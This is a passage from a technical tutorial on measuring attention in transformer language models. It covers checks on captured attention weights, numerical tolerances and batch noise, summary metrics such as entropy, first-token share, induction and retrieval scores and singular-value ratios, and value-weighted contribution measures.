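A tool can also pass all these tests while accurately recording a broken model. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) lists bugs that its own checks uncovered, including a converted copy of OLMo-3 with an attention parameter that had never been filled in. A test that checks whether different prompts produce different activations exposed the bug, because the activations at the last position were bit-for-bit identical. Comparing the logits with those of the original implementation would also guard against this problem, but matching logits don't guarantee matching internal activations. In another bug, the measurement software preprocessed the model's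 weights in a way that changed the residual stream values, and an analysis tool trained on the original values then gave a large error.

### Different patterns with the same output

In long texts the output test has a blind spot. Write one row of weights as $a$, with $n$ entries, and stack the value vectors into a matrix $V$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. The head's output is $aV$. A change $\delta$ to the row leaves both the output and the row sum unaltered if

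$$\delta V = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_n = 0.$$

The first condition gives $d$ equations, one per dimension of the head, and the second gives one more. With $n$ unknowns, there are at least $n - d - 1$ independent solutions. For 1,000 tokens and a head size of 128, that is $1000 - 128 - 1 = 871$. There are more if the value vectors don't span all 128 dimensions.

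*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved this result and showed that the altered weights can also stay positive. Softmax weights are all above 0, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. If nearly all the attention is on one token, the possible steps may be tiny.

The three-token example has no such freedom, since $3 - 2 - 1 = 0$. Adding a fourth token whose projected value vector is $(0.9, 0.05)$, halfway between those of the first two tokens, creates one free direction. The weights 0.65, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.1 give an output of $(0.36, 0.17)$, and so do 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, because moving equal amounts of weight from the first two tokens to the fourth doesn't change the output.

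In the first layer of a model with rotary embeddings, every occurrence of the word "the" has the same value vector, so a tool that swapped the attention weights on two of these occurrences would still reproduce the head's output perfectly.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of each row of attention weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. In BERT, whose heads have size 64, effective and raw attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and became less correlated as texts grew longer. The peak of raw attention on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention. Effective attention can include negative weights. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, proposed a version that keeps the row sum at 1 and argued that it is never negative, but it can be. For three tokens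 with one-dimensional values 1, 0 and −1, the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

The count of 871 assumes the weights can vary freely, but the model computes them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raised this objection and pointed out that the size of the key vector also matters. Once the keys are fixed, a row of scores depends only on one query, which has 128 components. Rows that add up to 1 form a 999-dimensional set. The rows in it that some query could produce form a subset of at most 128 dimensions, and the rows that give the right output form one of 871 dimensions. Since 128 and 871 add up to 999, the two subsets will generally meet only at isolated points. A tool that computes weights from the model's real keys is therefore unlikely to produce a wrong pattern that gives the right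 output. The risk is greater for tools that estimate weights, discard some of them or copy them out of a kernel.

### Checking individual weights with the log-sum-exp

With the log-sum-exp (LSE) from the fused kernel, you can check each captured weight separately. It should equal $e^{s_{ij} - \mathrm{LSE}_i}$, where $s_{ij}$ is the score computed from the saved query and key, and $\mathrm{LSE}_i$ comes from the model's own run. This check would reveal the swapped weights on "the", because the two keys are rotated differently and so normally give different scores.

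The stored LSE can also be used to test recomputed scores, because the weights it gives should add up to 1 in each row. An ordinary softmax can't provide this test because it rescales every row to add up to 1, even when the scores are wrong. If the recomputation in the earlier example leaves out the position encoding, the kernel's LSE of $\ln 10$ gives weights of 1/70, 1/10 and 1/10, which add up to about 0.21. This check would suit tools such as vLLM Hook, which Ko and colleagues designed to recompute attention outside the serving engine.

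PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.flex_attention* (2024) documents a function, still labelled a prototype, that returns the LSE for every head and query on request. FlashInfer, a library of fast attention kernels, can also return it. Two LSE values are comparable only if they use the same logarithm base. The LSE in the example is 2.30 in natural logarithms but 3.32 in base 2. Standard kernels return little else. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) found no fast kernel that returned the total attention each token receives, even though those totals take less space than the attention output.

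These calculations don't check whether each weight is matched to the right token. Many models add a special token at the start of the text, and a researcher who forgets it will assign every weight to the wrong word. The arithmetic will still be correct, so it's worth printing the tokens next to their weights for at least one short prompt.

### How close is close enough

Computed and recorded numbers rarely match exactly, so every test needs a tolerance. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 7 mantissa bits for bfloat16, 10 for FP16, the other common 16-bit format, and 23 for 32-bit numbers. The largest relative rounding errors are therefore about 0.4%, 0.05% and 0.000006%.

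Rounding the scores can cause larger errors than rounding the weights. In bfloat16, the software stores a score between 8 and 16 to the nearest 1/16, so it can be off by 1/32. Exponentiating turns that into an error of about 3%.

The table shows mean absolute errors from the comparison by Volodichev and colleagues with 64-bit arithmetic, for the worst combination of text length and input type.

| Quantity | Standard attention in bfloat16 | Fused kernel |
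|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | 0.011 | 0.0000011 |
| Largest weight in a row | 0.0043 | 0.00000015 |
| Weight on the previous token | 0.0005 | 0.00000003 |
| Attention output | 0.0035 | 0.00048 |

For the attention output, the fused kernel was only about seven times more accurate. Golden, Hsia and colleagues (2024), in *Is Flash Attention Stable?*, had instead found that in bfloat16 FlashAttention's output deviated about ten times more than standard attention's, and that the gap grew with text length. The results may differ partly because they tested their own reimplementation, which let them vary the precision at each step, whereas Volodichev and colleagues' kernel keeps its weights in 32 bits. The gap between standard and fused attention therefore depends on the code, so a researcher has to measure it for the kernel in use.

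Kernel developers often combine an absolute and a relative tolerance. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) accepts a result $a$ against a 32-bit reference $b$ if $|a-b| \le 0.01 + 0.01|b|$, and its kernels met this standard at lengths up to 32,768 tokens. That rule suits attention outputs, but individual attention weights need a mainly relative tolerance because an absolute tolerance of 0.01 is much too loose for them. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, each weight is 0.001, and a broken tool that returned only zeros would pass.

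A sensible way to set the tolerance is to run the test twice, once with the correct code and once with the deliberate error, and choose a value well above the first discrepancy and well below the second. The prompts should be real text. Volodichev and colleagues note that random inputs give nearly uniform attention, so they hide attention sinks and heads that focus on a single token.

### Batch effects and the noise floor

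The same prompt can also give slightly different numbers on different runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the order in a GPU kernel depends on the size of its input. Because a serving engine processes requests in batches, the order for one prompt can depend on how many others are in its batch. The resulting differences start small and spread through the layers.

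*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that repeating an identical matrix multiplication gives identical bits, while changing the batch size changes the result. The company then asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Richard Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". With kernels that keep the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

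Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this noise in token probabilities. They ran each test prompt 50 times in batches of 2 to 16, with other prompts chosen at random. For about 90% of the probabilities they tracked, the gap between the highest and lowest value was under 0.01%, but for about 1% it reached 5%. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, although the logits varied by similar amounts across all probabilities. The softmax causes this, and it has the same effect on attention weights. A small change $\varepsilon$ in one score changes its weight $\alpha$ by about $\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$, so an error of 0.03 moves a weight of 0.5 by 0.0075, but a weight of 0.01 by only 0.0003.

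Published studies disagree about which settings are worst. Fu and colleagues found more noise in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones, using batches of 8 to 32 and different hardware. Both measured token probabilities, not attention weights. Researchers therefore need to measure the noise for their own reading and setup:

1. Fix the text, including any generated part. Otherwise two runs may choose different tokens, and everything after that point will differ for a reason other than rounding.
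2. Run the text many times with different batch sizes and different accompanying prompts. Exact repeats on an otherwise idle machine would show no noise at all.
3. Compute the reading for each run, then take its standard deviation and range. With 50 runs, the standard deviation is itself accurate to about 10%.

This spread is the noise floor. If a head's weight on one token has a standard deviation of 0.002 across runs, the difference between two such readings has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2 \times 0.002 \approx 0.003$. A difference of 0.003 between two prompts therefore can't be distinguished from rounding noise. A difference of 0.03 is too large to be rounding noise, though it could still be ordinary variation between prompts.

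Higher numerical precision reduces the baseline mismatch between runs. Yuan and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model the same mathematics problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The answers diverged on more than 90% of the problems in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. They also proposed storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation.

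Fixing the order of additions also removes the variation, but it slows the model down. In a test by Thinking Machines with an 8-billion-parameter model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. The results then repeat exactly but still contain rounding errors. Running a few prompts in 32-bit arithmetic shows how large those errors are.

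## Summarising attention patterns as numbers

On a long text, each head produces too many attention weights to read directly, so researchers reduce a pattern to a few numbers, usually by computing a value for each row and averaging over the rows. The table gives six common measures for the row at position $i$, which can attend to $n$ tokens. The third column gives their values for the three-token example, with its weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last column gives their values for a head that spreads its attention evenly.

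| Reading | Formula | Three-token example | Even attention over $n$ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | $H_i = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$ | 0.80 | $\ln n$ |
| Normalised entropy | $H_i / \ln n$ | 0.73 | 1 |
| First-token share | $\alpha_{i1}$ | 0.7 | $1/n$ |
| Previous-token weight | $\alpha_{i,i-1}$ | 0.2 | $1/n$ |
| Attention distance | $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(i-j)$ | 1.6 | $(n-1)/2$ |
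| Self-attention | $\alpha_{ii}$ | 0.1 | $1/n$ |

Most of these values are hard to interpret without the number of visible tokens. If attention were spread evenly, each token would get a share of 1/3 in a row of three tokens and 0.001 in a row of 1,000. A first-token share of 0.1 is therefore low in the first row but 100 times the even share in the second.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely a row spreads its attention. It is 0 when one token receives all the attention and $\ln n$ when all $n$ tokens receive the same amount. For the example, it is $0.7 \times 0.357 + 0.2 \times 1.609 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.80$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Since $e^{0.80} \approx 2.2$, the row is about as spread out as even attention over 2.2 tokens. Dividing by the maximum, $\ln 3 = 1.10$, gives the normalised value of 0.73.

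Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens receive the attention, so reversing the weights to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 leaves it at 0.80. Low entropy doesn't establish that the attended positions are relevant, as *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) points out. It also doesn't show that the model is confident about the next token. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only −0.19 between attention entropy and the entropy of the next-token probabilities over 97,995 generated tokens.

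It also matters whether heads are averaged before or after the entropy is computed. Li and colleagues average the attention weights of all heads in a layer first. If two heads each put all their attention on a different token, each has an entropy of 0, but their average has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The result measures the spread of the whole layer, so it can't show whether any single head is diffuse. Averaging over queries can hide differences too. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plotted entropy query by query and found that it stayed below about 0.00001 throughout for some heads but varied between queries for others.

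Li and colleagues divide entropy by $\ln n$ to remove the growth that comes just from having more visible tokens. This correction is exact for a head that attends evenly to all visible tokens, but the normalised entropy of other heads can still rise or fall with row length. A head that always attends evenly to ten tokens has a constant raw entropy of 2.30, yet its normalised entropy falls from 0.50 in a row of 100 tokens to 0.25 in a row of 10,000. If a head instead scores one token 5 points above all the others, the same change in row length reduces that token's weight from 0.60 to 0.015 and raises the normalised entropy from 0.55 to 0.99, even though the scoring rule hasn't changed.

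*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that normalised entropy approaches 1 as the text grows, provided the softmax attention scores are bounded. If the highest and lowest of the $n$ scores differ by at most $R$, no weight can exceed $e^R/n$, so the entropy is at least $\ln n - R$. Dividing by $\ln n$ gives a normalised entropy of at least $1 - R/\ln n$. This lower bound rises with $n$, so normalised entropy can increase just because the text is longer.

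### Share of attention on the first token

The usual measure of an attention sink is the average weight on the first token. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) defines it for a text of $T$ tokens as

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=2}^{T} \alpha_{i1}.$$

The sum leaves out the first row because the first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) includes that row, then reports the fraction of heads whose average exceeds a threshold.

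Including the first row noticeably raises the average first-token weight on short texts. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over nine tokens, the average is 0.31 with the first row and 0.23 without it. Over 1,000 tokens, both averages are below 0.01. COAI Research's tutorial *05 induction heads* applied a threshold of 0.3 to a nine-word sentence and classified 510 of a model's 512 heads as first-token heads. Many of them may be sinks, but on such a short text this threshold barely separates sinks from heads that spread their attention evenly.

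The kind of token that comes first varies by model. "Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift" notes that Llama 3.2 starts with a dedicated start token, whereas Qwen2.5 by default starts with the first word or a chat-formatting token. In a model with a learned sink, a low share of attention on the first token can mean that the attention went to the sink instead, as it did in some heads in the tests for *MiniMax Sparse Attention*.

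A large first-token share also distorts entropy. Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 others. Its normalised entropy is 0.08, which suggests very concentrated attention. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) separates the first-token share from the spread of the remaining attention by dividing the other weights by $1-\alpha_{i1}$, so that they add up to 1. The normalised entropy over those 1,000 tokens is then 1. Reporting this value alongside the first-token share shows that the head attends mostly to the first token and spreads its remaining attention widely.

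Sinks can also form on tokens other than the first. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that a count of first-token heads misses sinks split over several tokens, and sums each column of the attention pattern to find them. Column sums tend to be larger for early tokens because more queries can attend to them. If each of nine tokens attends evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, the first column sums to 2.83 and the last to 0.11. *When Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) corrects for this by comparing the attention each token receives with the usual amount at a similar position in texts of similar length.

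### Previous-token, distance and self-attention scores

Olsson and colleagues compute a previous-token score by averaging $\alpha_{i,i-1}$ over ordinary text. It picks out heads like the one that copies information one position forward for a later induction head. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), a listing of the library's head-detection code, shows a more general version:

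$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is 1 for the pairs of interest and 0 for all others. By changing $P$, we can use the same formula to test for attention to earlier copies of the current token, or for induction.

The code has an option to leave out attention to the first token, which can change the result greatly. If a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token, 0.08 to the previous one and 0.02 to the rest, its previous-token score is 0.08 with the first token included and 0.80 without it. Both scores are correct, but the first is a share of all the head's attention and the second is a share of the attention left over after the first token is excluded.

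A high score can also depend on the text used to measure it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an article on a tool for browsing attention heads, describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that often attends from one piece of a split word to the piece before it. Text full of long words would raise that head's previous-token score, even though the head doesn't generally attend to the previous token.

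Attention distance is the average number of positions between a query and the tokens it attends to. A sink can make this average meaningless. At position 5,000, a head with 90% of its attention on the previous token and 10% on the first token has an average distance of about 501, although it attends to no token near that distance. A histogram would show the two distances separately. Li and colleagues found that distance statistics changed with the definition of entropy they used to sort tokens, while measures of concentration did not. With normalised entropy, the tokens with the most concentrated attention sometimes attended slightly farther back than the others.

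Self-attention here means the weight a token gives to itself, which lies on the diagonal of the attention pattern. It falls as the text grows, and if attention is spread evenly, it drops from 0.1 at position 10 to 0.001 at position 1,000. vLLM's Glassbox plugin records self-attention because earlier research linked it to confidence and factual accuracy. A causal pattern has only zeros above the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, and a measure based on those eigenvalues is a measure of self-attention.

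### Induction score

Olsson and colleagues measure induction on repeated random tokens, so that only exact repetition can guide the head. In ordinary text, a head could score well by attending to words that plausibly come next, without finding an earlier copy of the current token. They draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeat the sequence four times and put a start token in front. The score is the head's average attention weight from each repeated token to the one that followed its earlier copy, averaged over ten such texts.

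The highest possible score depends on how the calculation treats multiple matches. A token has one earlier match in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth, which makes $25 \times (1+2+3) = 150$ pairs in 75 rows. A perfect head puts a total weight of 1 on the matches in each of these rows. Averaging over pairs gives $75/150 = 0.5$, while adding up the matches in each row and then averaging over the 75 rows gives 1. The TransformerLens formula divides by the total attention in all 101 rows, including 26 that have nothing to match, and gives $75/101 \approx 0.74$. Scores from different tools can't be compared without checking which calculation each tool uses.

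The start token also affects the score. According to *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, induction heads often attend to the first token when the current token hasn't appeared before. Olsson and colleagues noticed that without a start token, some heads that match repeated text in real documents get unusually low scores on the random sequences. On text with few repeats, an induction head may have such a high first-token share that it looks like a sink head.

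Luger and colleagues instead average the weight on the same kind of pairs in ordinary text. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced precomputed metrics, including an induction score, for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. An ordinary-text score shows how a head behaves on the kind of input it usually gets, but the rule becomes ambiguous. A word such as "the" may have been followed by several different words earlier in the text, as *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. If a head correctly puts all its weight on one of five such words, the average over the five pairs is only 0.2.

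Literal matching doesn't fully describe even the induction heads of small models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' article, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing the attention scores of an induction head in a two-layer model with a simple rule for attending to exact matches and the first token. This recovered about 65% of the performance lost by ablating the head. Adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

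Both versions of the induction score compare the identities of tokens, so they miss matches on sound or meaning. In a poem that Luger and colleagues examined, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", matching the rhyme. "Gleam" hadn't occurred earlier, so the score includes no pair for it. They also found heads that matched translations, antonyms and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". A low induction score therefore rules out literal matching, but not induction in this broader sense. Even a high score isn't enough to identify an induction head, because Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires the head's output to raise the logit of the attended token, which can't be measured from attention weights.

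### Retrieval score

Researchers measure retrieval by hiding a short answer, called the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asking the model a question about it. At each generation step, a head counts as copying if the token with its largest attention weight lies in the needle and is the same as the token the model generates. The retrieval score is

$$R = \frac{\text{number of needle tokens the head copies}}{\text{number of tokens in the needle}}.$$

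In a simplified example from *When Long Helps Short* (2025), a head copies 13 words of a 17-word answer and scores 0.76. The head's overall score is its average over many needle positions and text lengths. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes how a threshold on this overall score separates retrieval heads from the rest.

Only the largest attention weight counts, so a head with 0.5 of its attention on the first token and 0.4 on the right needle token scores 0 at that step. The score also depends on the model copying the answer word for word. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) warns that the score can miss heads that retrieve information for a paraphrase or a chain of reasoning.

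A version that uses less compute needs only one forward pass and no generated answer. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted how often a head's largest attention weight at the answer position fell on the needle, and compared this count with a stricter score based on attention from the answer tokens. In an OLMo model, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.54. This is high enough for a rough search, but the two methods can select different heads.

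Averaging over steps can also hide changes between them. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) scored each generation step separately and found that different heads did the copying at different points in the answer.

### Singular values of the score matrix

Spectral readings describe the whole matrix of scores $S = QK^{\top}$ instead of one row at a time. Any matrix can be written as a sum

$$S = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

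where the $u$ and $v$ vectors have length 1 and the numbers $\sigma$ are the singular values. In each term, every row is a multiple of the same vector. If $\sigma_1$ is much larger than $\sigma_2$, the first term dominates and most queries rank the keys in nearly the same order, or in reverse. Glassbox reports the ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ as a measure of how sharply attention concentrates on one dominant pattern.

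vLLM's first draft describes a run of OPT-125m, a small language model with 12 layers. The prompt was "The future of artificial intelligence is", the model generated 64 tokens, and Glassbox measured head 0 in each layer every 16 steps. The later draft has some different values.

| Layer | Draft | Step 16 | Step 32 | Step 48 | Step 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 14.1 | 13.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
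| 1 | later | 14.1 | 14.4 | 14.1 | 12.5 |
| 3 | first | 12.2 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| 3 | later | 12.2 | 9.12 | 6.3 | 5.33 |
| 7 | first | 1.22 | 1.47 | 1.59 | 2.07 |
| 7 | later | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.59 | 1.32 |

The first draft attributes the steady ratio in layer 1 to attention on fixed positions, such as the start token, and the fall in layer 3 to attention spreading over more varied text. It attributes the rise in layer 7, from 1.22 to 2.07, to the text settling into a repetitive theme. The later draft no longer shows that rise and describes layer 7 as having no dominant direction. The values for steps 16 and 48 are identical in both drafts, but the others changed, so the later table may combine two runs.

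The ratio can change without any change in attention. If you add the same vector $c$ to every key, each score becomes $q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot c$. The extra term is the same for every key in a row, so the softmax cancels it. The singular values do change. Consider three tokens with the scores

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 0&1&0\\ 0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S' = \begin{pmatrix} 11&10&10\\ 10&11&10\\ 10&10&11 \end{pmatrix}.$$

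The singular values of $S$ are 1, 1 and 1, so its ratio is 1. Those of $S'$ are 31, 1 and 1, so its ratio is 31. The two matrices produce identical attention weights, with or without a causal mask. OPT's key projection includes a bias term, which is a vector of this kind. Any other component shared by all the keys has the same effect.

The later draft's figures for layer 1 are consistent with a large shared component. When the text length increased from 38 to 70 tokens, $\sigma_1$ grew from 1,067.9 to 2,004.5, a factor of 1.88. If the dominant pattern were spread over all the columns, $\sigma_1$ would grow in proportion to the length, by a factor of 1.84. If it were a single column of high scores on the start token, $\sigma_1$ would grow with the square root of the length, by a factor of 1.36. The head may still attend to the start token, but the ratio of 14 isn't evidence that it does.

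Glassbox also leaves future positions in the score matrix. At 70 tokens, they make up 2,415 of the 4,900 entries. Changing the top-right entry of $S$ from 0 to 20 raises the ratio from 1 to 20, but the model's attention stays the same because the causal mask removes that entry before the softmax.

Even without these two problems, the ratio wouldn't measure how concentrated attention is, because it ignores the size of the scores. Multiplying $S$ by 10 leaves the ratio at 1 but makes each query with all three keys visible put more than 99.9% of its attention on one token. A head that always attends to the previous token also has a ratio near 1, because each query attends mainly to a different key. If all the keys are identical, attention is uniform and the ratio is infinite.

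Subtracting the mean key from every key before computing the singular values removes the effect of a vector shared by all the keys, so the ratio is 1 for both $S$ and $S'$. In Glassbox's method, this takes only one subtraction per key. With rotary embeddings, the subtraction has to come after the rotation, or it will alter the attention weights. The mean query should not be subtracted, because a vector shared by all the queries can favour some keys over others and so affect the softmax.

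Subtracting the mean of each row's visible scores from that row and then setting the masked entries to 0 removes future positions as well. This is easy to do on the full matrix for 70 tokens. Neither draft reports a ratio with either control, so the run doesn't establish that attention spread out in layer 3 or became more focused in layer 7.

### Separating context length from a change in attention

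During generation, each new token lengthens the attention rows, so a measurement such as entropy can drift even if the head treats tokens exactly as before. The drift is smaller when the prompt is long. In the Glassbox run, the text grew from about 22 tokens at step 16 to 70 at step 64, which would add $\ln(70/22) = 1.16$ nats to the entropy of a head with even attention. With a 1,000-token prompt, generating 50 tokens would add less than 0.05 nats to the entropy of the same head.

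The cleanest control keeps the query tokens the same and adds earlier text. Hu, Hu and colleagues did this in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), using 100 passages and models trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens. Compared with its value at that length, the attention entropy of a model with full attention changed by an average of 0.71, 1.66 and 2.64 nats at 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. If attention had been spread evenly over all tokens, entropy would have risen by 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 nats. The larger changes show that at least some heads did not simply keep an even spread of attention as the number of tokens grew.

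Stable entropy didn't guarantee good retrieval. At 32,000 tokens, entropy in two sparse-attention models had changed by only 0.15 and 0.22 nats, yet the first found a single hidden fact in 100% of tests and the second in 25%. The two models differed in how often they selected the part of the text containing the answer.

Both versions should use the same continuation when measuring attention on generated text. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* feeds the reference answer into each model it compares and measures attention from the positions that predict the answer's first three tokens, so differences in what the models would have written can't affect the result. Comparisons between models should also use texts of the same length. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) tests all its models at several fixed lengths and finds that models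 trained on longer texts have lower attention entropy at every length.

When the earlier text can't be varied, a researcher can run the same model on many unrelated texts and average the measurement at each position. Subtracting that average removes the usual effect of position and leaves what is particular to the text being studied. Li and colleagues avoided comparing responses of different lengths by ranking tokens within each response and taking the top and bottom 20%. They also repeated the analysis with entropy computed from only the largest weights or only the weights at fixed positions, and found the same separation between the two groups.

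Comparing layers within one forward pass is simpler, because the same position normally sees the same number of tokens in each layer. Sliding-window layers are an exception, so each layer needs its own value of $n$. Uniform attention over a window of 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 6.93 nats, compared with 9.01 over a full text of 8,192. Head numbers don't correspond between layers, because heads in different layers learn their roles independently. A plot of head 0 across layers therefore doesn't follow a single component. It is fairer to compare the distribution of a reading over all the heads in each layer.

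## Measuring what attended tokens contribute to the output

Entropy, first-token share and the other summaries of an attention pattern use only the attention weights. A head's output to the residual stream also depends on the projected value vectors that those weights multiply. If a token's projected value vector is close to zero, a head can give that token almost all of its attention and still write almost nothing. In the three-token example, the first token has a weight of 0.7 but a vector of length 0.22, while the second has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2.

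### Weight, length and direction

Treating the attention weight as a token's contribution assumes that all the projected value vectors have about the same length and point in about the same direction. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, dropped the first assumption by multiplying each weight by the length of its vector:

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\| = \alpha_{ij}\,\|\tilde v_j\|.$$

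In the example, this value-weighted attention is 0.16 for the first token, 0.40 for the second and 0.14 for the third. The second token now ranks highest, and the token with 70% of the attention scores about the same as the one with 10%.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. Earlier research had found that many of BERT's heads attend heavily to the separator token at the end of each paragraph, and that changing those weights hardly affected the predictions. The vector lengths explain why, because the heads that attended most to a separator tended to give it the shortest vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separator tokens, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also reduced the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors than rare ones. The attention weights alone would not have shown this,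 because they were almost unrelated to word frequency.

Length still leaves out direction. The three lengths in the example add up to 0.70, but the head's output is only 0.40 long because the vectors partly cancel. The contribution weight that Cunningham and Muça Cirone introduced takes this into account by measuring how far each weighted vector reaches along the output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij} \times \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \times \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j).$$

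For the first token, the weighted vector is $(-0.14, 0.07)$ and the output is $(0.36, 0.17)$. Their dot product is $-0.0504 + 0.0119 = -0.0385$. Dividing by the squared length of the output, 0.1585, gives −0.24. The table shows the factors for all three tokens.

| Token | Attention weight | Relative length | Cosine | Weight × length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
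| Second | 0.2 | 5.02 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Third | 0.1 | 3.55 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Contribution weights add up to 1 because the weighted vectors add up to the output, and the output's dot product with itself is its squared length. A negative weight means that the token's weighted vector has a component opposite to the head's output.

The formula also works for a whole layer, with the combined output of all the heads in place of $o_i$, but the results can be very different. Suppose a second head outputs $(-0.36, 0.83)$ at the same position, so the layer's output is $(0, 1)$. The first head's three tokens now contribute 0.07, 0 and 0.10. The second token's contribution falls from 0.91 to 0 because the second head cancels everything that token added, and the first token's contribution becomes positive. A published contribution weight is therefore hard to interpret unless you know which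 output it refers to.

Contribution weights are easy to misread for two reasons. They can be far outside the range from 0 to 1 when the output is small. For example, if two weighted vectors of 1 and −0.9 lie along the same line, the output is 0.1 and the contribution weights are 10 and −9. Also, a token whose vector is perpendicular to the output has a weight of 0, even though removing it would change the head's output.

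### Testing the measures by removing tokens

If a measure ranks tokens correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should badly damage the model's predictions, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should do little harm. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran this test on Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They scored each token in each head by averaging its contribution over all positions that could attend to it. They then set the selected tokens' projected value vectors to zero, layer by layer, so each change carried through to the layers above. They measured damage as the rise in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

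The experiments compared four measures, using the absolute value of the contribution weight. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, contribution weights did best and attention weights worst. Attention weight times length came in between, and dividing it by the length of the layer's output improved it slightly. Adding direction, as contribution weights do, produced the largest gain. The order was much the same on educational web pages, with some deviation for DeepSeek-7B. The lead of contribution weights shrank when tokens were ranked across all layers at once instead of within each layer, but it held in most conditions. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on several question-answering and language tests also held up through more removals when tokens were selected by contribution weight.

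The test favors measures that use the value vectors, because it removes tokens by zeroing those vectors. But perplexity also depends on what the later layers do, so these measures weren't guaranteed to do well.

A more serious limitation is that the main test never removes sink tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone counted a token as a sink if its cosine similarity with the start token was above 0.95, and argued that removing sinks would hide any effect of removing meaningful words. In an appendix test that allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the largest contribution weights degraded them gradually.

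Cunningham and Muça Cirone take the collapse as evidence that attention weights wrongly rank sinks as important. But the test treats a larger rise in perplexity as the better result, so attention weights perform best in this version. The collapse shows that the models depend on their sinks, which contribution weights rank low. Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, also deteriorated early when the researchers removed low-ranked tokens, because most measures ranked some of its sinks near the bottom. The evidence therefore supports using contribution weights to rank ordinary tokens, but a low contribution weight doesn't mean a sink is safe to remove.

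### How much the attention weight explains

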